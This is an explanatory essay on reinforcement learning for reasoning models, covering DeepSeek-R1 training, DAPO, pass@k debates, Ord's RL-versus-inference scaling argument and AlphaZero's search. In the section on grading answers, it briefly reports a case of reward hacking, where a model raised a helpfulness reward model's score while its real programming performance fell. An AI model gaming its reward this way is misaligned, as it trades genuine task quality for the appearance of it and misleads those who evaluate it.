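DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base without showing it any worked solutions. A short template required the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for following this format.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. These figures come from the revised paper, a version of which appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. The January 2025 preprint gave 71.0% for the single-answer score. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, but the gain is equivalent to solving about 19 more of them, and accuracy rose on other tests too. On the hardest level of MATH,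 a collection of competition problems, it went from about 55% to 90%.

The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the model was not rewarded for length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek describes this as an "aha moment" in which the model learned to reconsider its work.

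Some of this has a simpler explanation. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both length and accuracy jumped. The base model's pretraining data also contained plenty of reasoning, including web pages with answers by OpenAI's models. RL clearly made reflection more common, but it's less clear that the model had to discover it.

R1-Zero was awkward to use, since it mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages:

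1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples. Most came from R1-Zero's own correct answers, which people and another model had rewritten (Dev1 in the table).
2. It applied RL as before, with an added reward for staying in one language (Dev2).
3. It collected about 600,000 correct solutions, mostly from the Dev2 model, and 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned the original base model on all of them (Dev3).
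4. It ran RL again on a mixture of reasoning problems and general requests (R1).

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | IF-Eval (following format instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (preference of a judge model) | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 1444 |
| Dev1 | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 1534 |
| Dev2 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 1687 |
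| Dev3 | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 1746 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 2029 |

Supervised data helped most with instruction following. The first few thousand examples added 25 points on IF-Eval but left the model 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME. The next round of RL recovered most of that loss. The finished R1 was far better than R1-Zero at following instructions and at competitive programming, but it was barely ahead on AIME, nine points behind on a Chinese mathematics olympiad test, and also behind in science. Strong mathematical reasoning therefore did not require worked examples, at least with a base model as good as DeepSeek's.

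All of this cost little compared with pretraining. Training R1-Zero and R1 and creating the supervised data took 147,000 GPU hours in total, which DeepSeek prices at $294,000, not counting the base model.

### DAPO and entropy collapse

Other groups had trouble reproducing these results. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied plain GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and reached 30% on AIME 2024, compared with the 47% DeepSeek had reported with the same base model. In *DAPO* (2025), they traced the gap to several faults in the procedure and published their fixes, code and data.

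One fault was entropy collapse. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a choice between tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1% has an entropy of 0.06. During training the entropy fell quickly, until the model's answers to some questions were nearly identical. Such answers tend to be all correct or all wrong, in which case the model learns nothing from the group.

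Clipping contributed to this. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the objective stops rewarding the increase, while for a token at 0.9 the limit is 1.08, which is no limit at all. Habits can strengthen freely, and a rare good idea cannot. *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 1.28 and left the lower one at 0.8. It also made three other changes:

- Dynamic sampling discards groups that are all correct or all wrong and draws new questions until the batch is full.
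- Plain GRPO first averages over the tokens in each answer, so each token in a 10,000-token answer counts a hundredth as much as one in a 100-token answer. *DAPO* gives all tokens equal weight, so long good answers teach more and long rambling ones cost more.
- An answer that ran past the length limit used to count as wrong, even if the reasoning was sound. *DAPO* first ignored such answers and then introduced a penalty that grows gradually as an answer nears the limit.

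The researchers also dropped the drift penalty, because a model that learns long reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. As they added the changes one at a time, the AIME score rose from 30% to 36%, 38%, 41%, 42% and finally 50%, in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used. Dynamic sampling, which they added last, brought the largest gain, eight points, but it might have brought less if they had added it first.

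*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the link between entropy and accuracy depends heavily on the task, so low entropy is not always a bad sign. It also found that models can keep improving without losing entropy. The paper traced entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages, the ones training makes more likely, and reduced it by giving those tokens a different weight. Models with stronger collapse were also worse calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy less well.

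Much of the work since then has been about which problems to weight most heavily. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps *DAPO*'s dynamic sampling but amplifies the advantages on hard questions.

### Grading answers that no program can check

Mathematics with a numerical answer suits this training unusually well. *DAPO* describes rewriting problems so that every answer was a whole number, and DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its RL data because it could not check them reliably. Sheryl Hsu, an OpenAI researcher, also told Scientific American that proofs are hard to evaluate, and that a real answer may be mostly correct with a few errors, or correct but badly written.

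Developers get around this by having a model grade the answers, which is easier when the model has a reference answer to compare with. To filter solutions for R1's supervised data, DeepSeek gave its V3 model both the reference answer and the attempt and asked whether they agreed. Open-ended requests have no reference answer, so DeepSeek had V3 compare each pair of answers four times, randomising their order because models tend to favour an answer for its position. It kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner, balanced the lengths so that longer answers would not win automatically, and trained a reward model on the result. It trained a second reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe".

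*Writing-Zero* (2025) uses a judge model for creative writing. The judge compares each text with another from the same group, so nobody has to define an absolute scale of literary quality. This fits GRPO well, because GRPO only uses differences within a group.

Training against a model grader helps only for a while. In one DeepSeek run, the score from the helpfulness model kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, a case of reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage. R1's AlpacaEval score rose from 62% to 88% in that stage, but this large gain should be read with some caution because a model grades that benchmark too.

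Answers are even harder to check in research mathematics. OpenAI presented attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and noted that their correctness was hard to establish without experts. Experts can review ten proofs, but not the millions of attempts in a training run. If the model can write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step.

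### Whether RL teaches anything new

GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model has already produced. Many researchers have concluded that RL makes existing abilities more reliable without adding any. They usually test this with pass@k, the probability of solving a problem at least once in k independent attempts. For a model that solves the problem with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

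A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.95^64) of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If a base model looks incapable when given one attempt but solves nearly every problem when given 64, RL may mostly add reliability.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested open models on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after RL. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but their base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved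 at least once in 256 attempts fell.

Simple changes on individual problems can raise average accuracy while lowering pass@64. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and RL raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy rises from 5% to 45%, but pass@64 falls from 96% to 50%.

Correct answers in mathematics can be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would hit the right one in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare correct answers and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 hard questions in a set of school problems, and for 5 of 6 on AIME. The pattern was the same in programming, where solutions that pass a full set of tests are hardly ever guesses. Sampling more randomly from the RL-trained model to restore its lost entropy did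 not close the gap.

They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the RL-trained model's answers, but they tested this on only two problems. A comparison with distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's written reasoning, is more persuasive. A small model trained on R1's solutions scored clearly higher than its base model at every k. So the test can detect when training widens a model's range of abilities, and RL did not widen it in these experiments.

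### Longer training and harder problems

ProRL, a 2025 paper from Nvidia, argued that earlier experiments had been too short and too narrow. Its researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. They penalized the model for drifting from a reference model, which they reset regularly. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the starting model never solved, even with many attempts. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest, while pass@128 fell on some of the mathematics that the starting model already did well. The starting model had already learned from R1's solutions, so it was not a plain base model.

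Longer training also had limits. *BroRL* (2025) reports that ProRL stopped improving at about 3,000 steps with 16 answers per question. Further training moved its mathematics score from 61.69 to 62.08 and then to 62.02. With 512 answers per question, the model improved again, gaining 1.48 points in programming, compared with 0.74 from more steps with 16 answers. The gain is small but expected, since larger groups are more likely to include rare correct answers alongside incorrect ones.

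*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why pass@k can fall even while a model learns to solve new problems. If one in eight of the model's answers to a problem is correct, its estimated pass@256 is already practically 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it keeps shifting probability from rarer solutions to those the model already favours. In the paper's main experiment, continuing from the 5th to the 20th pass through the training problems raised average accuracy on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

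They then trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts. GRPO would learn nothing from these, but they gave wrong answers a reward of −1 and did not subtract the group average, so training still pushed the wrong answers down. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Their full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), gives each problem a weight according to how much it could still add to pass@k:

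| Model | MATH-500, one attempt | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| BBG | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

This is good evidence that the losses Yue and colleagues found come from the usual recipe and not from RL itself. The evidence for new abilities is weaker. The ten-point gain on AIME amounts to three problems, and on the other three benchmarks BBG matched the base model at k = 256 or beat it by less than half a point. Chen, Zheng and colleagues also point to problems that the base model failed 256 times and that became solvable during training. But a model with a 0.3% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail 256 times in a row almost half the time, and would then have better than even odds of solving it in the next 256 attempts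 without any training. Chen, Zheng and colleagues did analyse sampling noise. Their experiments cover only models with about 7 billion parameters and a single training set.

Guidance from a teacher is another way to help models solve harder problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gave models this guidance on problems at or beyond their limit, then used RL to consolidate what they had learned. Single-attempt accuracy and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. This is also what one would expect from Yue and colleagues' view of distillation, since the new ideas came from the teacher.

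### Combining familiar steps

RL can bring new problems within a model's reach by making it more reliable at steps it already gets right some of the time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, consider a problem with five steps, each of which the model gets right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 70%, that probability rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

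To test this, Wang and colleagues invented four algebraic systems, used GRPO to train models only on single operations, and tested them on chains of two to five operations. Success rates on the chains correlated with the product of the success rates on the individual steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. Some individual skills got worse even as the average improved.

Whether the longer chains count as a new ability depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. Wang and colleagues count a problem as beyond a model if 128 attempts all fail. But with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt, the untrained model would have a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, and a 91% chance in 1,000.

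Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether models can learn to combine skills by practising them separately. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) used tasks on data structures, such as search trees and hash maps, and found that models trained on separate skills were much worse at combining them than models trained on combined tasks. The result probably differs from Wang and colleagues' because the tasks differ. A chain in their experiment repeats one kind of operation, while operations on a data structure affect each other, and a model that practises each operation alone never sees those interactions.

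When models do practise combining skills, they can learn to combine them in new ways. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After RL, models handled problems with more numbers than they had trained on and built expressions with structures they had not seen, but they remained unreliable on some deeply nested structures. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) likewise found that RL after supervised training helped models apply familiar text-editing functions in deeper combinations.

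The pattern that Yue and colleagues found may not hold for agents. They had suggested that RL might do more if a model could act repeatedly and react to the results. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) trained models on such tasks, including navigation and programming over several turns. The trained models continued to outperform their base models as the number of attempts grew. The result was the same for three RL algorithms and several model families, although the models were again small, at 4 to 8 billion parameters.

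*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concluded that RL changes the distribution of a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. This supports the view that RL mostly selects among things the model can already do. It is also compatible with Wang and colleagues' mechanism, which requires only better selection at each step.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that RL improves what a model already does well and may produce new behaviour at the edge of its competence. This fits the experiments better than either extreme. Standard GRPO on familiar mathematics mostly changes how often the model solves problems it could already solve, and the best evidence that RL adds new abilities comes from tasks where the starting model was weak or had to combine steps.

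### What pass@k can show

Pass@k measures how many problems a model can solve within k attempts, which matters in practice if a verifier can pick out the correct attempt. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts are most valuable on problems a model rarely solves, which are the ones it tends to stop solving after RL. The paper recommends reporting which problems the base model solved but the trained model doesn't, because an average hides them. A user who sees only one answer and can't check it benefits from the trained model's higher single-attempt accuracy, but not from the base model's wider coverage.

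Pass@k cannot prove that a model lacks an ability. A model that gives every token a nonzero probability will eventually write any solution, so pass@k approaches 100% for every solvable problem as k grows. The claim that a solution "already exists" in the base model is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of attempts. Yue and colleagues allowed up to 1,024, which is practical to run. Their conclusion holds for problems that a base model solves once in a few hundred attempts, but leaves open whether the same is true of problems it would solve once in a billion.

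### Proofs of open problems

In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical statements that people had failed to prove for decades. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI reasoning model, proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that had been open for more than half a century. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the prompt included an instruction not to give up. OpenAI's next model, Astra, solved ten major open problems before its release. These results rule out the idea that reasoning models can only repeat solutions from their training data, but they don't show whether the ability to find new proofs came from pretraining or from RL.

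One episode suggests that models can have considerable ability that nobody has used. After OpenAI announced Astra's results, people gave one of the problems, the existence of non-sofic groups, to GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable, and both models proved it in an ordinary chat. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz takes this as a sign of an "overhang" of proofs that existing models could have found if someone had asked. Because Sol and Fable had also been through RL, the episode doesn't show whether their base models could have done the same.

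The distinction between new and more reliable abilities matters least in practice for long proofs. If a proof takes 200 independent steps and a model gets each right 90% of the time, it succeeds about once in 1.4 billion attempts. At 99.5% per step, it succeeds more than once in three. Real models can notice and repair mistakes, so the true figures will differ, but small gains per step could plausibly bring an otherwise unreachable proof within reach. Researchers could test the distinction directly by giving the base model behind Sol or Astra the same problems, the same amount of inference compute and a program to check the proofs. OpenAI has not published such a test.

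## Gains from more training and longer thinking

After pretraining, a company can get better results by using more compute for RL, which it pays for once, or for inference on each task, which it pays for every time someone uses the model. If a $10 million RL run improves a model that answers a billion questions, the run adds one cent to the cost of each answer. Making every answer ten times as long multiplies the cost of each by about ten.

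### Ways to spend inference compute

The simplest way for a model to think longer is to write a longer chain of thought. The user has to wait for each step, though, and an early wrong assumption can spoil everything that follows.

The model can also attempt the same problem several times in parallel and submit the most common answer. Suppose a problem has two possible answers and a solver is right 60% of the time. A vote among five independent attempts comes out right if at least three of them are right, which has a probability of

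10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

Voting therefore raises accuracy from 60% to about 68%. If the solver is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to about 32%, because the majority usually settles on the wrong answer. More votes strengthen both effects:

| One attempt | Vote of 5 | Vote of 101 | At least one of 5 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 2% | 92% |
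| 60% | 68% | 98% | 99% |

When a problem has many possible answers, the correct one can still win the vote even if a solver reaches it only 40% of the time, as long as the wrong answers are spread out. This helps to explain why voting raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's AIME score from 78% to 87%. Voting also needs answers that a program can match, so it works for whole numbers but not for essays, since no two essays will be the same.

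With a perfect verifier, one correct attempt out of five is enough, so the success rate in the last column of the table is the same as pass@5. Imperfect verifiers do much worse on hard problems. If 1% of a model's attempts are correct, and a verifier accepts all of those plus a tenth of the wrong ones, only about 9% of the accepted attempts are correct. Making more attempts doesn't change that percentage.

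Several agents can also share a task. One might divide a programming job into parts, give each part to a different agent, and have another review the results. This saves time when the parts don't depend on each other. But if five agents each independently get their part right 90% of the time, all five parts are right only 59% of the time, so the group needs good tests or a good reviewer. The agents also use tokens to explain their work to each other.

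### Why attempts are not independent

The percentages above assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. But real attempts share the same weights and prompt, so if the wording of a question misleads the model once, it will probably mislead it again. In the extreme case, a solver scores 60% because it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. Neither voting nor a perfect verifier would improve its score.

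Real models fall between this extreme and full independence. METR typically gives a model eight attempts at each task when measuring how long a task AI agents can complete. METR (2026) lists results for six public tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had not solved every time. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in every attempt at three, 83% and 86% of attempts at two others, and none at the sixth. The average is 78%. If every attempt had a 78% chance of success, the probability of eight failures in a row on one task would be about five in a million.

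METR also tried a statistical model in which all attempts at a task share one success probability, with a variance of 0.1 × p(1 − p) around the predicted value p. With that much variation, the 60% solver would reach about 66% instead of 68% with five votes, and about 74% with an unlimited number. METR's tasks are not questions with two answers, so these figures only illustrate how a modest correlation can limit the value of voting.

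### Ord's comparison of RL and inference

OpenAI published two charts with o1 that plot accuracy on the AIME, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Both use a logarithmic compute axis that covers a factor of about 100. The philosopher Toby Ord compared their slopes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025). A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.

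Both lines are roughly straight, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. If a tenfold increase in inference compute adds s points and a tenfold increase in RL compute adds s/2, then multiplying inference compute by k and RL compute by K gives the same gain when

s × log₁₀ k = (s/2) × log₁₀ K, or K = k²

By this rule, matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes 10,000 times more RL compute, and a tenfold increase in RL compute gives about the same gain as a threefold increase in inference compute.

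Ord checked the rule against OpenAI's later models. A chart from the launch of o3 shows accuracy on another version of the AIME rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold across o1 and o3. In another chart, o3 uses about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score, which fits the rule because o3 was trained with about ten times as much RL compute. GPT-5 uses about a third as many tokens as o3 on a programming test and a science test. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but OpenAI has not disclosed how much GPT-5 received, so this isn't an independent check of the rule.

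The 10,000 figure is a round number. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, a 60-point gain takes about 4,300 times more RL compute, and the slope of the o3 chart gives about 7,400. A more important limitation is that nearly all the RL data come from one company and one mathematics competition. Ord argues that other companies' models are about as good as OpenAI's, so their RL probably doesn't scale much better.

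Ord had earlier compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the Sonnet released in October 2024, assuming they share a base model. On the hardest MATH problems, the newer model was 6 points better at the same answer length and gained another 28 points by writing up to 30 times as much. On a mock AIME, it gained 4 points at the same length and another 45 from longer answers. On GPQA Diamond, those gains were 9 and 15 points. As with o1, RL probably also contributed to the gains from longer answers.

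Critics made a similar point about Ord's exchange rate, which treats RL and inference as substitutes. They argued that RL also raises the level at which longer thinking stops helping. One asked whether Grok 4's base model, with 100 times the inference compute, would match the finished Grok 4. Ord agreed that RL makes longer thinking useful, but replied that a company then has to pay for both. The two positions are compatible, because the exchange rate describes small moves along OpenAI's curves and gives no reason to think that a model without RL could reach the same scores.

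### The forecast of a slowdown

Ord also compared RL with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, suggest that matching such a step takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. By the squared rule, matching it through RL would take a million times more RL compute.

The first millionfold increase in RL compute was feasible because RL started with so little. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord therefore expected one or two more jumps from scaling RL while it added little to the total, after which further gains from compute would come mainly from more inference.

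AI progress did not slow in the following year. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 169.9 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4, while 机器之心 reports 186.3 for an internal Anthropic model from November. This progress undermines the broader forecast but doesn't refute Ord's estimate of how RL scales, because companies also improved their algorithms and base models. The forecast assumed that pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall steeply a few months later. According to 机器之心, Jared Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any one training run.

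### How much a model can learn from one score

Ord's other argument, about how much information RL provides, appears in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token. Picking one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already predict much of the text, so Ord estimates that each token adds about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

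A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit for a whole attempt. If the model succeeds with probability p, the exact amount is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail reward gives the model at most 1 bit of information per attempt on average when its success rate is 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, the model learns at most 0.0001 bits per token. An agent's attempt at a long task might take a million tokens, which lowers the limit to a millionth of a bit per token, about three million times less than in pretraining.

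R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts per step, which provided at most 5.3 million bits (less than a megabyte) of information about whether its answers were correct. Over that training, its accuracy on AIME rose from 16% to 78%. Evidently, a small amount of information can improve a model a lot if the base model already has most of the abilities it needs.

Ord acknowledges that these figures are upper limits and that some information is more valuable than other information, as whether a proof is correct matters more than the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. Rewards for partial success could also provide more than one bit. He tentatively concludes that RL can make a model very good at the tasks it trains on but won't produce the broad, unplanned gains that pretraining did.

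The low information RL yields per unit of compute does not by itself explain why its gains came so slowly in OpenAI's charts. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute for each bit, the curve would shift right on a logarithmic axis but keep its slope. The slope would become shallower only if the information per unit of compute fell during training. This could happen as attempts get longer, or as more problems become too easy to teach the model anything.

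### A curve with a ceiling

Straight lines like those in OpenAI's charts can't continue forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve instead:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after an amount C of RL compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches with unlimited compute, for a given base model and set of problems. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. At four times C_mid, a model has made 80% of its possible gain if B is 1 and 94% if B is 2. B and C_mid therefore describe how efficiently training moves the model toward A.

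The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most used a model with 8 billion parameters and ran for 3,500 to 16,000 GPU-hours each. To measure progress, Khatri and colleagues held back 1,000 mathematics problems and had the model attempt each 16 times after every 100 training steps. In the longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the results up to 100,000. They also predicted a larger model's results at 45,000 GPU-hours from its first 16,000. An ordinary power law did much worse, predicting that the 8-billion-parameter model would eventually reach 100% when it was levelling off near 65%.

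These predictions are good, but they span only a factor of two to three in compute. Ord's estimates span factors of thousands, and nobody has shown that a single curve holds over such a range.

Changes to the training method affected the two parts of the curve differently:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A different objective (CISPO or GSPO) in place of *DAPO*'s | Much higher ceiling |
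| Larger batches | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Longer answers, from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | Higher ceiling, lower efficiency |
| Dropping problems the model solves at least 90% of the time | Higher ceiling |
| Writing new answers while training is still updating the weights | Much higher efficiency, similar ceiling |
| Different ways of scaling the advantages | Little effect |
| 8 to 32 answers per problem, with the same total number of answers | Little effect |

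The arithmetic matters because the chips that generate the answers and the chips that update the model run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. These differences distort the ratio that GRPO uses to correct its updates. CISPO also helps because it caps a token's weight but still lets the model learn from it, whereas *DAPO*'s clipping can stop a token from contributing to an update.

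Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid them one at a time. Most of these versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in efficiency. For example, going back to *DAPO*'s objective lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77 but hardly changed the ceiling. Several of the ceiling effects in the table therefore depend on the rest of the recipe. More precise arithmetic mattered a lot for the original method. With ScaleRL, it mattered very little for the 8-billion-parameter model but helped the larger one.

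The larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a much higher performance ceiling and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute. A better base model can therefore improve performance more than a large increase in RL training, which would help explain why companies returned to improving pretraining in 2026.

*IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) is about how best to scale the compute used to sample attempts. That compute can go toward more problems per update, more attempts per problem or more updates. For example, R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 updates, in groups of 16 attempts per problem. With groups of 512 and the same number of problems per update, it would have reached the same total in only 325 updates. Larger groups are more likely to include a rare success, but the model then has far fewer chances to use what it has learned.

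### How companies divide training compute

RL's share of training compute has grown quickly. Khatri and colleagues report that R1-Zero's RL took about 100,000 GPU-hours, 3.75% of what its pretraining took, and that RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3 and by a similar factor from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Grok 4's training compute was split evenly between RL and pretraining. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that split but were probably close.

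RL's share of compute depends on whether it is measured in chip time or operations. Epoch AI assumes that pretraining uses 15–35% of a chip's theoretical speed and RL only 5–20%, because RL spends much of its time generating text. At the midpoints, RL takes twice as much chip time as pretraining for the same number of operations. R1-Zero's 3.75% of GPU-hours would then be about 1.9% of operations. If Grok 4's pretraining and RL used equal numbers of operations, RL would have taken about twice as much chip time.

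These figures cover only a model's final training, so they leave out experiments and failed runs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation among the three measurements that the company now shares with the public.

### METR's note on output tokens

In METR's research note of 5 December 2026, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that capability scores showed no break in 2026 because models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Techkoll reports that the three had expected a break because loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence.

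Suppose one model scores 40% with 1,000 tokens and gains 5 points each time its token budget grows tenfold. A second model starts at 35% but gains 15 points each time. The first model is better with short answers, but with 100,000 tokens it scores 50% and the second scores 65%. A benchmark with no token limit would rank the second model higher, even if the first had a lower pretraining loss.

Ord's charts give this idea mixed support. The RL-trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained much from longer answers, as METR's explanation requires. But from o1 to o3 and from o3 to GPT-5, the curves moved to lower token counts by about a factor of three, and Ord does not report that they became steeper. Those models may have needed fewer tokens for the same work, or they may have been able to work productively for longer, which would also fit METR's explanation. To test its explanation properly, METR would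 need scores for many models at several fixed token budgets, and the loss of each base model.

### The cost of each task

If accuracy rises from 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference compute, each tenfold increase adds 30 points. An attempt that costs one cent at 20% accuracy would cost ten cents at 50% and a dollar at 80%. The average cost of a correct answer would rise from 5 cents to 20 cents and then to $1.25. With a perfect verifier and independent attempts, the cheapest approach would therefore be to make short attempts until one is correct. In practice, short attempts almost never solve some problems, and those require longer thinking.

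More RL can lower the cost of each task. By Ord's rule, a tenfold increase in RL reduces the tokens needed for a given score by about two-thirds, so it saves money if it costs less than two-thirds of what the company would otherwise spend on running the model (inference). If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds 9% of the pretraining bill, and the company saves money if it would otherwise spend more than about 14% of that bill on inference. If RL already costs as much as pretraining, the same increase adds nine times the pretraining bill, and inference spending would have to exceed 13.5 times that bill. This calculation excludes the value of tasks that the model could not do before.

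Cheaper chips and better algorithms also reduce the cost of inference. Ord assumes that efficiency improves about threefold a year. At that rate, a company could use 1,000 times more inference per question for the same price after about six years. The supply of chips may not keep up with such growth. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them.

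Critics of Ord's forecast argued that customers will pay more as models take on longer and more valuable tasks. Ord doubted that most consumers would, since a $20 monthly subscription comes to less than a dollar a day. The argument is more plausible for businesses. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, using 1,000 times more inference raises the price to $10, which is too much for a casual question but very little for a day's worth of programming.

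## Planning by search and planning in text

Chess programs plan by searching through possible moves, while language models usually plan in a chain of thought. Developers have also combined the two by using a search program to decide which lines of reasoning a language model should continue. Tree search had by far the best record when reasoning models appeared in 2024, but DeepSeek trained R1 without it.

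### How AlphaZero searches

AlphaZero, from Google's AI lab DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, knowing only the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a neural network that looks at a position and gives each move a probability, called its prior. The network also gives the position a value, an estimate of how the game will end. A method called Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses these guesses to build a tree of possible continuations. It adds one position at a time, in four steps:

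1. *Select.* From the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest score until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet.
2. *Expand.* It adds that position to the tree.
3. *Evaluate.* The network estimates the position's value and the priors of the moves available there.
4. *Back up.* The program includes the new value in the average for every move on the path and adds one to each move's visit count.

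Silver and colleagues describe the score only in words. The formula appears in Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, who kept AlphaZero's constants for board games:

score(a) = Q(a) + C × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)),  with C = 1.25 + ln((N + 19,653) / 19,652)

Q(a) is the average value found after move a, here on a scale from 0 (loss) to 1 (win). P(a) is the prior, N(a) is the number of visits to the move, and N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. The second term is large for moves with a high prior and few visits.

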